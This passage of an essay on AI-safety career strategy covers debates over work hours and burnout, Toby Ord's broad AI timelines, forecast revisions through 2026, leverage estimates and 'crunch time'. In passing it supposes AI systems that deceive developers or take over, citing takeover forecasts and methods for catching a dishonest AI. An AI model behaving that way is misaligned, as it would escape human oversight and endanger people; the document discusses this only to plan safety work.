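Shlegeris replied that he agreed with much of this and might explain later where he disagreed. Another reader, Nisan, thought it unwise to take a 60-hour job just to find out whether it leads to burnout. Nisan suggested trying different jobs and teams, noticing which tasks give energy and which drain it, and getting more done per hour. Sébastien Larivée doubted that insight depends much on hours worked, and cited the mathematician June Huh as an extreme example.

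### Putting numbers on the disagreement

Neither Shlegeris nor Salamon calculated how much more valuable present labour would have to be, so these figures are hypothetical. One person works 60 hours a week for 18 months and then leaves for good. Another works 35 hours a week for five years. Each year, an hour of work is worth d times what it was worth the year before. If d is 0.9, an hour next year is worth 90% of an hour now, and an hour the year after is worth 81%. One point is the value of working one hour a week throughout the first year.

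Sprint: 60 × (1 + d/2)

Steady work: 35 × (1 + d + d² + d³ + d⁴)

The sprinter's second year counts for half because it lasts only six months.

| d | Sprint | Steady work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75 | 68 |
| 0.58 | 77 | 78 |
| 0.7 | 81 | 97 |
| 0.9 | 87 | 143 |
| 1.0 | 90 | 175 |

The sprint breaks even when labour keeps about 0.58 of its value each year, a yearly loss of about 42%. It wins if the yearly loss is 50% and loses badly if it is 10%.

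McAleese's estimates of the field's growth give a rough idea of d. If the value of an hour's work is inversely proportional to the number of people working, the 21% annual growth in technical staff puts d at about 0.83. The whole field grew by roughly 40% a year between 2022 and 2025, which would make d about 0.71. Steady work is the better choice at either value.

Short timelines lower d further, because work done after transformative AI arrives may come too late to matter. In the invented forecast given earlier, the chance that it has not arrived falls from 100% at the start of 2027 to 57% at the start of 2031, or by about 13% a year. Combined with 40% growth, this lowers d to about 0.62, and steady work leads by only 84 points to 79. Someone with shorter timelines than that could reasonably side with Shlegeris. But if people also become 15% more productive with each year of experience,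 as Salamon's point about veterans suggests they might, d rises to about 0.71 and the gap widens again, to 99 points against 81.

The formula assumes that the sprinter will certainly break down, but Shlegeris was talking about someone who tries 60 hours and finds out whether they can sustain it. If d is 0.9, a person who manages 60 hours for the full five years earns about 246 points, so trying is worthwhile if the chance of lasting is above roughly 35%. That chance is hard to judge beforehand, and people who are proud of their stamina may overestimate it.

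The formula also assumes the 35-hour worker would get the same job, whereas Shlegeris's point was that this person wouldn't. If the steady worker does other work instead and d is 0.9, the sprint is better when an hour of that work is worth less than about 61% of an hour in the job. Salamon's remark about the next candidate weakens the case for sprinting, since it means that an organisation gains less than the sprinter's full hours. The formula also counts a tired hour as equal to a fresh one and leaves out the effects on colleagues and on the sprinter's own health.

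Someone who started such a sprint when the essay appeared would have left the field around January 2024, while a steady worker who started the same day would still have been there in the autumn of 2026, when alarm about the strongest models was spreading among the staff who build them.

### What an hour on a hobby is worth

Salamon's case for general-purpose capacities is weakest in its specifics. In another comment, she recalled that in about 2008 she and others had tried to picture what success would look like if many people came to care about AI safety. Funding had since matched her highest hopes, but she wanted to know why fewer people than she had hoped were making films, doing many kinds of science and learning all about the world while watching for clues about AI.

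steven0461 had a blunt answer, which was that people thought it would cost more than it was worth. If Salamon disagreed, she should explain how an hour spent on Egyptology, repairing motorcycles or writing fan fiction does more good than one more hour of thinking about AI risk. Showing that such an hour has some use wouldn't be enough, because the hour on AI risk has some use too. steven0461 could not understand why building this argument was not at the top of her list.

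In the only direct reply, Vladimir Nesov argued that civilisation as a whole has to stay alert to great dangers, while individuals may live as they like, because their lives are part of what civilisation exists to protect. That gives people a reason to repair motorcycles whether or not it helps with AI, but it doesn't address steven0461's question, which was about usefulness.

Salamon's point about maps gives only part of an answer, because it doesn't include an estimate of what general learning is worth. If a research project has a 5% chance of being on the right track, an hour spent on it is worth, on average, a twentieth of an hour on a project that certainly is. An hour of general learning that helps in every scenario is therefore a better use of time if it is worth more than a twentieth of an hour on the certain project. For mathematics or managing a group, that seems plausible. The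 case for fan fiction would have to depend on rest, friendships or the chance of an unexpected idea, all of which are hard to measure. The number of hours already worked also matters, since the sixtieth hour of work in a week is probably much less useful than the thirtieth, and the first hour of a hobby may be worth more than the tenth.

The evidence that people were losing their hobbies was also thin. Salamon had written that a number of people told her effective altruism or AI safety work had left them unable to have serious hobbies or intellectual interests. When Howie Lempel asked how many, she could easily think of five who had said so unprompted, and she considered two of them better placed than most to reduce AI risk. She guessed there were about 20 more, based on conversations that she had partly interpreted, and warned that she might have primed them. Another reader, Laura B, asked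 whether the same people would have neglected themselves in any line of work, since the community seemed prone to depression anyway. Salamon agreed that someone should try to work out the causes in detail.

### How readers took it

By September 2025 the essay had a score of 340 on LessWrong, which lists it among the best posts of 2022. Ruby, who curated it for the site, thought many people needed to hear it at a time when more people were coming to believe that AI would arrive soon and probably be disastrous. Readers leaned towards Salamon in her argument with Shlegeris. LessWrong lets people vote separately on whether a comment is worth reading and whether they agree with it. His comment and her reply scored similarly for worth, 45 and 40, but his net agreement score was −1 and hers was 31.

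The praise made Salamon uneasy. After Rob Bensinger wrote that the essay seemed to be pushing a pendulum back from overwork, she began to suspect that many readers had taken it as a rallying cry against burnout and had voted for it to show which side they were on, which she did not want. She wrote that "Don't burn people out" was arguably becoming a sacred value, and that people find it hard to reason openly around sacred values or to admit evidence against them. The essay's score shows that readers welcomed its message, but that is also what one would expect if she was right to worry.

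Pace's later review, written for LessWrong's annual look back at an earlier year's posts, is more informative because it describes what changed for him. The essay had made him notice that he is drawn to emergencies, where all the choices are forced and he doesn't have to take responsibility for anything else. He had also lowered his estimate of how many real emergencies there are, partly because of the section that Salamon had cut. He gave the essay a +9, which according to *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* means "extremely important". Of the 5,330 posts published in 2022, 168 were eligible for the final vote.

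Writers were still citing the essay four years later. The links listed under it include a 2023 collection of mental health resources for people working on AI alignment and a March 2025 comment recommending the essay to readers of an EA Forum post called *Everything's An Emergency*. The most recent is Schmied's *A simple argument for trying less hard*, from June 2026, which starts from the risk that trying hard distorts judgment.

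Three of the later posts are by Salamon. In *Ethical Design Patterns* (September 2025), she says one useful ethical rule of recent decades is that people should often do good, normal human things while caring about AI risk. In a footnote to *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, from the same month, she says that fear and urgency had helped create "tricky dynamics" at CFAR, and refers readers to the 2022 essay.

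She explained what she meant in *What's going on at CFAR?* in December 2025. She wrote that in CFAR's earlier years she was always scared about AI risk and felt she was in an emergency. She paid most attention to workshop guests who might work on AI safety, donate or spread the group's ideas, and was too tired to take much interest in people with unfamiliar skills. Between 2012 and 2020, many staff worked 60 hours a week or more, and their social lives in the community became distorted. She wanted the revived CFAR to run on part-time staff whose lives were no worse for working there, without relying on a distant benefit from AI to justify sacrifices, and she planned to close it if that was impossible.

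This comes closer to testing her argument than anything in the original essay, but it is one person's account of her own organisation, and it comes from a fundraising appeal, where she had good reason to contrast the new CFAR with the old. It also doesn't rule out Shlegeris's view. During the years of 60-hour weeks, CFAR ran dozens of workshops with about 1,900 attendances, and some attendees went on to work in AI safety, though nobody knows how many would have done so if the staff had worked shorter hours.

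## Toby Ord's case for planning for both early and late arrival

Toby Ord bases his argument on when AI will arrive, whereas Anna Salamon's advice depended more on how poorly people understand their situation. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay that Forethought published in March 2026, he asks how people should plan when nobody can know when transformative AI will arrive. Forethought is a research group that studies how the world could handle the arrival of advanced AI. Ord is a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative and the author of *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk.

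Ord writes about which projects to take on and says little about working hours or rest. But a ten-year project needs someone who can still work in the tenth year, so his argument also affects the pace of work.

### Why disagreement should widen a forecast

Ord wants people to replace both short and long timelines with broad ones, which give substantial probability to transformative AI arriving within a few years and to it arriving decades later. His main reason is that well-informed people disagree. Someone who is confident in a narrow range of years must think it very unlikely that the experts outside that range understand the question better. Those experts come from several fields, and no single person can check everything they know. For example, if a planner trusts two forecasters equally, and one gives a 60% chance of transformative AI by 2030 while the other gives 10%, the planner should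 estimate about 35%. That is high enough to require a plan for early arrival, and it still leaves a 65% chance that transformative AI comes later.

The experts also tend to be less certain than their reputations suggest. Ord cites a 2023 summary of leading forecasts in which every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. His own median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away, with a 10% chance of arrival before about 2029 and a 10% chance of arrival after about 2126.

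Ord's best example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over most AI research during that year. Kokotajlo has a reputation for short timelines. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028 and had a median of 2030, with an 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050. Ord broke this forecast down by American presidential term.

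| Presidential term | Chance of arrival |
|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% |
| The term after that, to January 2037 | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

A government that planned only for the next presidential term, when AI is most likely to arrive, would be wrong roughly two-thirds of the time. It would have no protection if AI came sooner and would make no use of the extra years if AI came later. Ord imagines a policymaker concluding from this forecast that the forecaster has no idea, since AI could come next year or six terms from now. He thinks that is a fairly good summary, and a better one than "4 years", which most people would take to mean three to five.

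A minister can't respond to broad uncertainty about when AI will arrive by picking the most convenient date. Ord compares this to a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts soon, but it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, which will take years. Waiting for AI experts to agree would also be a mistake, because the uncertainty will probably last until events are under way, when only crude responses will be possible.

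One forum reader objected that the events in Ord's definition of transformative AI are quite different from one another, and expected people to argue for years about whether AI could take over. Ord agreed that the events are vague and might not happen together, but kept them because they track the deadline for safety work. A more precise threshold, such as AI that can replace 99% of remote jobs, would depend partly on how hard the last few jobs are to automate, and some of those may stay with humans for legal reasons unrelated to the deadline.

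The argument from disagreement also assumes that the experts are about equally good at forecasting. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked this assumption against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is a reason to give more weight to people with short timelines. But forecasting 18 months of progress is easier than forecasting when AI will transform the world, because nobody knows how many further abilities AI needs to do that.

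### How forecasts moved during 2026

Kokotajlo revised his forecast within weeks. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published on 2 April 2026, he moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his median from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also brought forward their medians for AI at the level of top experts, the threshold in Ord's example, by about a year and a half. They made these changes mainly because AI had progressed faster than they expected on long coding tasks.

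In August the AI Futures Project again reported slightly shorter timelines and clarified that its forecasts now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Anyone who uses them for planning therefore has to account separately for the chance that governments or companies slow development.

When Wiblin (2026) interviewed Ord on 2 July for *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord's median arrival date was still 2038. He could not rule out arrival within nine months but thought it unlikely. He expected growth in computing power to slow. He also pointed out that recent leaps had come mostly in subjects such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer and the AI can practise repeatedly.

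The biggest change came in November. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded on 10 November with *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all thought AI would probably surpass the best human teams at AI research during 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. Their estimates of the chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Even the lowest was above the 28% that Kokotajlo had given for the period up to January 2029 in the forecast Ord used.

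Others moved in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026) collected reactions in *Quickly, There's No Time*, including a prediction by the safety researcher Paul Christiano that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics.

Tadepalli (2026) at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* he wrote that METR had measured only how fast AI was speeding up AI research. People with long timelines usually expect the delay to come later, when an AI that excels at AI research has to become excellent at everything else, for instance because data from other fields is hard to collect. METR's estimate does not cover that step. He also suspected that part of the acceleration came from Anthropic having more computing power for experiments.

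Ord's premise that experts disagree therefore still held at the end of 2026, but early arrival looked considerably more likely than it had in March. If one forecaster put the chance of arrival before 2028 at 50% and another put it at 5%, a planner who weighted them equally would estimate about 28%. That is still a broad forecast, but a three-year project looks much riskier under it than under Ord's own numbers.

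### What a slow project loses

Ord uses the example of writing a book to show how uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive affects a career decision. After *The Precipice* came out in 2020, he thought there wasn't enough time to write another. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. A book needs about five years to have a real effect, counting planning, the publishing deal, writing, the wait for publication and another year or more for readers to act on it. Ord gives a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives within five years. If the book would be worthless in that case, its expected value is still 80% of what it would otherwise have been.

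With a different forecast, the same book could be a bad idea. The last column of this table shows how many times better the book would have to look than the next best option, before accounting for AI, to remain the right choice. It assumes the next best option pays off immediately.

| Chance that AI arrives within five years | Value the book keeps | How much better it must look |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 1.25 times |
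| 50% | 50% | 2 times |
| 65% | 35% | 2.9 times |
| 90% | 10% | 10 times |

Someone at 65%, the top of Lifland and colleagues' range, would be in the third row or lower, because that figure covers only the period before 2028.

Ord told Wiblin that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value this way, and that a project with 10 or 100 times the impact of the alternatives would easily make up for that loss. He also thinks people put too much weight on regret. Someone who has spent four years on a project that AI makes pointless may feel like a "chump", but the decision could still have been right given what they knew when they started.

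The 80% figure leaves out the growth of the field, which makes direct work worth more now than later. Ord thinks this effect is sometimes larger than the loss from arriving too late. At McAleese's growth rate of 21% a year, the field would be about 2.6 times as large after five years. If a slow project looks three times as good as direct work now, the 1 in 5 chance of being too late reduces that to 2.4 times. If the project's value also falls in proportion to the growth of the field, it ends up 0.93 times as good as direct work, or slightly worse. A project that looked ten times as good would still be about three times as good after both corrections.

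Some slow projects may become more valuable as the field grows. A book that draws newcomers into AI safety may do more good once there are organisations to employ them, and a treaty may become easier to negotiate when more officials understand the problem.

Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after they account for AI timelines. He reasons that people's best option is often several times better than their second best. With both corrections in the example above, a five-year project would need to look about 3.2 times as good as the alternative, so his guess is plausible if gaps that large are common. He gives no data on how common they are.

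A project may also keep some value if AI arrives before it is finished. In a 2025 LessWrong exchange about long-horizon research, Vladimir Nesov argued that people could hand an unfinished research agenda to capable AI systems, giving them guidance beyond their own judgment. Charbel-Raphaël estimated that the work would be about a tenth as useful in that case. If an unfinished project keeps a tenth of its value, the expected value of Ord's book rises only from 80% to 82% of its full value. For someone who is 90% sure that AI will come first, a project's expected value rises from 10% to 19%. The adjustment therefore matters most to people with the shortest timelines, though it suits research better than a book or a political career.

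### What changes if AI comes late

Ord compares arrival in 2028 with arrival in 2035. In 2028 the United States would probably have the same president, and the leading companies and technologies would be familiar. By 2035 there would have been two more presidential elections. A burst bubble might have ruined today's leading AI companies. American export controls might have backfired by giving China a reason to build its own chip industry and 13 years to get good at it. China might have invaded Taiwan and cut the West off from its main source of chips. Unemployment caused by AI could be above 10%, and voters might demand regulation that no politician would propose today. People who warned about AI might also have lost credibility after so many years without the transformation they predicted.

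Ord concludes that people who take late arrival seriously should be more open to approaches that would not work in today's world and less enthusiastic about ones designed for its particular politics and companies. They should also be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever is currently in charge, avoid statements that would discredit them if AI came late, and spend less time following the daily news about which company is ahead. The advice about news is the closest he comes to telling people how to spend their day, and it would probably help someone who can't stop thinking about work.

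The slow projects that he thinks suit such a world include:

- founding a research field, an organisation or a company
- building a movement
- writing a book or doing foundational research
- completing a PhD or making a major career change
- rising through a government or another large organisation
- training promising students in AI safety or governance

Most of these look worse than quicker options if only the next three years count, but their results can keep growing. In 2009 Ord and the philosopher Will MacAskill started Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people had joined by 2026. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe, about ten years before the essay, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what the words meant. Hundreds of people now work in the field.

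These examples show how much a slow project can achieve, but Ord chose them knowing that they had succeeded and that transformative AI had not arrived in the meantime. Most new organisations and research fields are not this successful, and a fair estimate of the value of slow projects would have to include the failures.

Ord warned that none of this means people can slack off. He thinks they are in a race and don't know whether it is a sprint or a marathon, so time matters either way. His essay therefore supports spending five years on a PhD, but it doesn't directly support working less. It does so only indirectly, because the PhD is a long project and a student who collapses in the second year loses it as well as their health.

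### The dispute over leverage

Leverage is how much a given amount of work changes the outcome if a particular scenario happens. Two people can agree that AI will probably come late and still disagree about what to do, because one thinks that work matters far more if AI comes early. Ord partly accepts this reasoning and recommends giving short timelines somewhat more attention than their probability alone would justify, since the world would be least prepared for them. But he worries that AI safety workers may have gone beyond insuring against early arrival and started betting on it.

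In the leading reply on LessWrong, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed that forecasts should be wide, but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. Besides the current shortage of people working on the problem, he gave three reasons why such work has more leverage. It is easier to plan for a world that resembles the present one. Early arrival is more dangerous, and he thought most work makes more difference when the danger is greater. People also think more concretely about the near future, which he expected to protect them from some biases.

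Ord also considered early arrival fairly likely, with perhaps a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. These numbers were close to his own view before adjusting for other experts' opinions. He usually reports forecasts this way because if everyone reported adjusted views, the same opinions would be counted repeatedly. Adjusting made his forecast a bit wider and its median somewhat later.

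Greenblatt also argued that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at long timelines is less often useful if AI comes early. For example, a method for catching a dishonest AI system in 2027 might still help in 2035, but a training programme whose first students graduate in 2034 would not help in a crisis in 2028. Another reader doubted that work aimed at short timelines is so harmless. The reader wrote that companies such as Anthropic use the possibility of early arrival to justify building the most advanced AI themselves, which speeds up the whole field. That is a serious drawback if AI would otherwise have come late.

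Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from January, reached a more divided answer. It compares full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045, and separates two ways of doing good:

Benefit of preventing takeover = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

Benefit of improving the future = improvement in its value × chance of avoiding a takeover

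The first formula accounts for how good the future would be if no AI takeover occurred, which people often leave out. Preventing a takeover achieves less if a dictator then seizes power or a war destroys much of civilisation. Forethought estimated the future's value in each scenario by multiplying the chances of avoiding extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes, giving power to people with good enough values, and avoiding later failures of reflection or cooperation. Two people made separate estimates, on a scale where 1 means avoiding all of these failures.

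| Full automation of AI research by the end of | First estimate | Second estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

The estimates for 2027 differ by a factor of almost five, mostly because one estimator was much more optimistic about people's values, but both estimators rated 2035 highest. Very early arrival increases the risk that a few people seize power. Very late arrival makes China more likely to lead, which both estimators thought would also increase that risk. The first column has a small error. The four chances given for 2045 (75%, 95%, 55% and 40%) multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14. Correcting this lowers the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to about 75% but doesn't change the order.

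On these estimates, preventing a takeover is worth 29% or 54% more in 2035 than in 2027. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Forethought thinks it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would achieve the larger reduction in the 2027 scenario. It is less convinced that funders would, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully before the end of 2027. The supply of money and people also has more time to grow if AI comes later. The effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year, and eight more years at that pace would make it two to six times as large.

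The second formula favours late arrival. Forethought expects a takeover to be less likely if AI comes later, so work on improving the future is more likely to matter. It recommends that people doing such work, for example preventing AI-enabled coups, focus on scenarios more than ten years away. Greenblatt found a similar counterargument the most sympathetic. He didn't agree with it at the time, but he was very uncertain.

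Forethought called the note rough, and its estimators admitted that they might have ranked 2027 first on a different day, so the numbers can't settle the argument with Greenblatt. They do show that the disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest, because Forethought also favours short timelines for experienced people who can work directly on preventing a takeover. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much of the field's effort should go into making the future better, beyond keeping humanity in control of it.

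### One person and the whole field

To decide where effort should go, a planner has to multiply each scenario's probability by its leverage. The table below uses the invented forecast from earlier and invented figures for leverage.

| Arrival of transformative AI | Probability | Leverage | Probability × leverage | Best share of the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2029 | 35% | 3 | 1.05 | 51% |
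| 2030–2036 | 35% | 2 | 0.70 | 34% |
| 2037 or later, or never | 30% | 1 | 0.30 | 15% |

If only one person worked on AI safety, and that person was equally good at everything, they should prepare for 2027–2029. A whole field should divide its people among the scenarios, because the thousandth person preparing for the same one adds much less than the first. The last column assumes that each doubling of the people working on a scenario helps by the same amount. The best division then assigns people to each scenario in proportion to its probability multiplied by its leverage. In a field of 1,100 people, about 560 would prepare for early arrival, 380 for the middle period and 160 for late arrival.

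The best choice for the next person to join depends on what everyone else is doing. Dividing each product by the share of people already working on that scenario gives the relative value of one more worker. If 80% of the field were preparing for 2027–2029, 15% for the middle period and 5% for late arrival, the values would be 1.3, 4.7 and 6.0. A newcomer would then do more than four times as much good by preparing for late arrival as by preparing for 2027–2029, even though late arrival is the least important scenario in the table.

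But the result depends heavily on the forecast. After the news of November 2026, someone might put the probabilities at 70%, 20% and 10%. With the same leverage, the best division would then be about 81%, 15% and 4%, almost exactly the one that looked lopsided before. So whether AI safety workers are betting too heavily on early arrival depends partly on timelines, and nobody has measured how they divide their effort. Ord wasn't sure whether they are, and said that it is hard to know everything people are working on.

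One forum reader thought Ord was wrong about this. The reader argued that too many people were trying to make AI safe and too few were trying to delay it, even though safety work is less likely to succeed the sooner AI arrives. Many others were researching problems besides AI safety without asking how anyone would solve them if AI came in a few years. In the reader's view, the field talks a great deal about short timelines but has not prepared well for them. A table like the one above can't show this problem because it counts the people preparing for a scenario without assessing whether their plans would work.

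Ord advises individuals to specialise. He told Wiblin that governments and the safety community should make sure somebody is working on every plausible period, but that no single person has to cover them all. An evaluator who can test this year's models should keep doing so, and a civil servant with a rare chance of reaching a senior post in ten years shouldn't leave just because AI might arrive first. If the field were already divided in the best way, one more ordinary worker would be equally useful in any of the three groups, so the choice would depend on personal suitability.

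This relieves individuals of some pressure, because a person who prepares for arrival in 2035 isn't neglecting 2028 as long as others are preparing for the earlier date. One reader on LessWrong found the essay heartening for people who are too young or have too little money to do much soon. The reader wrote that a student could throw away a career to try to stop AI now, but only once, so the student should do it when it would make a difference.

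## Saving effort for a decisive period, or setting a date to reassess

Ord points out that nobody knows whether AI safety is a sprint or a marathon, so people can't pace themselves toward a known end. Some writers would hold effort in reserve until events show that a decisive period, or crunch time, has begun. Valentine instead picked a date and wanted worried people to stop and reconsider if the world still looked normal by then.

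### Preparing for the final exam

Around the start of 2021, a LessWrong writer discussed the claim that most work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) will happen in the last few years before the deadline. If so, the main job until then is to prepare the people who will do that work. The writer called the last stretch, of a few months to a few years, "final crunch time" and compared it to an exam.

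Researchers could get jobs close to the most advanced systems, practise running quick experiments, and learn the subjects they would later wish they knew. They could also fix their procrastination and poor sleep while losing a month would still do little harm. The writer suggested spending a week or a month each year working as productively as possible regardless of expense, for example by paying someone to be always available to talk through problems.

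The writer expected ambitious people to misjudge how much rest they need. Some would work so long that extra hours did harm, and others would rest just enough to keep functioning, which is less than the amount that would make them most productive. The writer wanted everyone to experiment before the crunch to find how much rest works best for them, and to keep to that amount even during it.

One commenter suggested fire drills, in which a team spends a day or a week pretending that a company has just announced a breakthrough. Another asked who would declare crunch time and on what grounds, and worried that people would spend much of the available time arguing about it.

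### Cotra's account of crunch time

Ajeya Cotra described the period in more detail in an interview that Wiblin recorded on 20 October 2025 and 80,000 Hours published the following February. Cotra had led technical AI safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and has since joined METR. In her account, crunch time begins when AI has automated all or nearly all of the research needed to build better AI, and ends when AI becomes too powerful to control. Progress that people had expected to take ten years might take one or two during this period. Her default estimate is that crunch time lasts 12 months, but she also mentions six months and six years.

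Cotra doesn't expect test scores to clearly mark the start of the decisive period, because models soon reach the top of each test and researchers have to write harder ones. She would rather know what share of a company's code changes are both written and reviewed by AI, since progress is limited while people have to approve everything. The clearest sign would be a company noticing that its discoveries were speeding up, but that sign would come late. Companies have commercial reasons to keep such information private, and a company far enough ahead might also keep its best models to itself. An outsider who planned to sprint when the signs appeared might therefore miss the start.

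Once the period begins, Cotra wants companies and funders to move as much AI labour as they can from improving AI to protecting people from it. AI systems would help align their successors, fix software flaws before attackers found them, develop defences against new diseases and help governments negotiate. Funders would also change what they pay for. Open Philanthropy spent more than 80% of its grant money on salaries in 2025, but Cotra could imagine most of it going on computing within a few years.

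Saving effort for a decisive period only works if that period is long enough to use. If AI became superintelligent within days or weeks, or if early systems were good only at AI research, people who had saved their effort would never get to use it.

Before crunch time, Cotra would concentrate on work that takes a long time whatever AI can do, such as stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines. She also thinks it takes years for the public to become familiar with an idea such as a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down. She wants governments to remove the red tape that stops them using AI, and safety groups to keep testing whether AI can do their work. Funders could hold shares that rise with the price of computing, so that they could still afford it during a rush. She said people "absolutely shouldn't be waiting" for crunch time to act.

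*Slowing AI*, a short post about delaying dangerous AI, raises the question of how buying time now trades off against buying it later, which also applies to personal effort. Cotra's account suggests that long working hours will not be the scarcest thing in crunch time. Her main worry is that companies won't redirect their AI labour to safety. In her example, a company has the equivalent of 100,000 very smart people and puts only 100 of them on safety. Someone who persuaded the company to raise that share from 0.1% to 1% would add the equivalent of 900 researchers, whereas someone who went from working 40 hours a week to 60 would add half of one. Influence and good judgment would therefore matter more than stamina, and arriving exhausted would probably reduce both.

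Cotra also hopes that the period will last much longer than a year. If clear warning signs appeared, she would want the world to take 10 or 20 years over the transition. Kokotajlo's team has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). If such a plan succeeded, crunch time would take up a large part of a career, too long for anyone to sustain a sprint.

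When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its foundation left hundreds of people without grants they had been promised. Cotra, who had never made a grant before, made about 50 in roughly six weeks. But she became worn down only later, after she took over the technical safety programme in late 2023. Her manager had left, nobody above her had time to debate her plans with her, and she found it hard to delegate. In September 2024, after eight years of hard full-time work, she took four months off. By October 2025 she had a manager who made use of her work, and she noticed that she was working more than she had just before the break and that it felt easier. Her experience suggests that how much effort a person can make depends on their working conditions as well as on how much they have saved up.

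### When crunch time keeps beginning

People had said it was crunch time well before Cotra's interview. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI, had used the term for the whole present era, so the LessWrong writer added the word "final". Readers forgot it, and the writer came to regret the name. One reader replied that final crunch time had already begun.

In early 2025 an EA Forum writer saw "a good chance we're entering crunch time". The writer's reasons included shorter timelines, Donald Trump's return to the presidency, enormous spending on data centres, and the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had matched a leading American method at far lower cost. The writer asked people to make sure their work could have an effect within a few years and to give less weight to plans that would take longer. Suggestions included working at a leading AI company, campaigning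 to the public and building contacts in the new administration. One commenter disagreed about working at AI companies, saying that researchers there mostly seemed worse placed to do research than those outside.

The podcaster Nathan Labenz republished Cotra's interview in spring 2026. In The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*, he wrote that crunch time was "arguably here now". He noted that Cotra's January predictions about AI had started to come true in the first couple of months of the year. Anthropic's new Mythos model had also reportedly found previously unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Labenz asked readers to get involved, use AI as much as they could whatever their work, and consider applying for free career advice.

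Both writers wanted people to change what they were doing or to start doing something, but neither asked anyone to work longer hours. Still, a reader saving a year of hard effort for crunch time could have taken either announcement as the signal to begin. Someone who started in February 2025 would have been finishing as 80,000 Hours published Cotra's interview, and might have spent much of 2026 recovering.

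Suppose a sprint adds 20 hours of work a week for a year. If it turns out to be a false start, the person then has to work 20 hours a week less than usual for a year. In ordinary years, the gain and the loss cancel out. If an hour in the decisive year is worth far more than an hour in any other, the sprint is worthwhile only if this year is more likely than next year to be the decisive one, so an announcement would need to establish that it is.

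If the year of arrival is the decisive one, a sprint in 2027 would be a mistake under the invented forecast from earlier, because the chance of arrival is 10% in 2027 and 15% in 2028. A sprint in 2028 would make sense, because the chance falls back to 10% in 2029. But if recovery took two years instead of one, even 2028 would be a bad choice, because 2029 and 2030 together have an 18% chance. Evidence that crunch time is close therefore does not justify a sprint unless it also shows that waiting another year would probably be too late.

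By the end of 2026 there was better evidence than either writer had. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before, which is close to the late but clear sign that Cotra described. But it is well short of full crunch time in her sense, because at double speed ten years of progress takes five years rather than one or two.

### Valentine's date

Valentine wrote his post in mid-2025, 31 months before January 2028. He had joined the community around LessWrong in 2011, and he compared its talk about AI to a Shepard tone, a repeating sound that seems to keep rising in pitch. The danger always seemed to be getting closer, and for sensible reasons. People who wait for the alarm to die down before questioning it may therefore never question it. He called his post a collective "stop loss order", after an investor's advance instruction to sell a share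 if its price falls too far.

He supported the warnings under way in 2025 and wasn't asking people to stop worrying then. He had even ordered a copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a new book on the danger. But if the situation felt basically the same in 2028, he wanted the community to ask whether its strategy of frightening people into action was working. He also wanted it to consider that emotional work might matter more than AI strategy, and to agree on a future it wanted, beyond avoiding disaster. He hoped people would stop calling outsiders "NPCs", after the scripted characters in video games, and seriously consider that things might turn out fine.

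Valentine's suspicion that fear was driving the forecasts came partly from his parents. When they were young, they had heard that the air would become unbreathable by the 1970s, and they treated every later alarm as more of the same. His father thought people who couldn't face their own deaths turned plausible problems into threats to the whole world. Valentine's own theory was that many very clever people carry distress from before they could talk. In his account, describing a horrifying future to one another lets them express that distress and feel heard, but it doesn't comfort them, so the descriptions get worse. He was not sure this was happening, but offered it as one example of how frightening ideas could spread for reasons unrelated to their truth. He accepted that AI posed a real problem.

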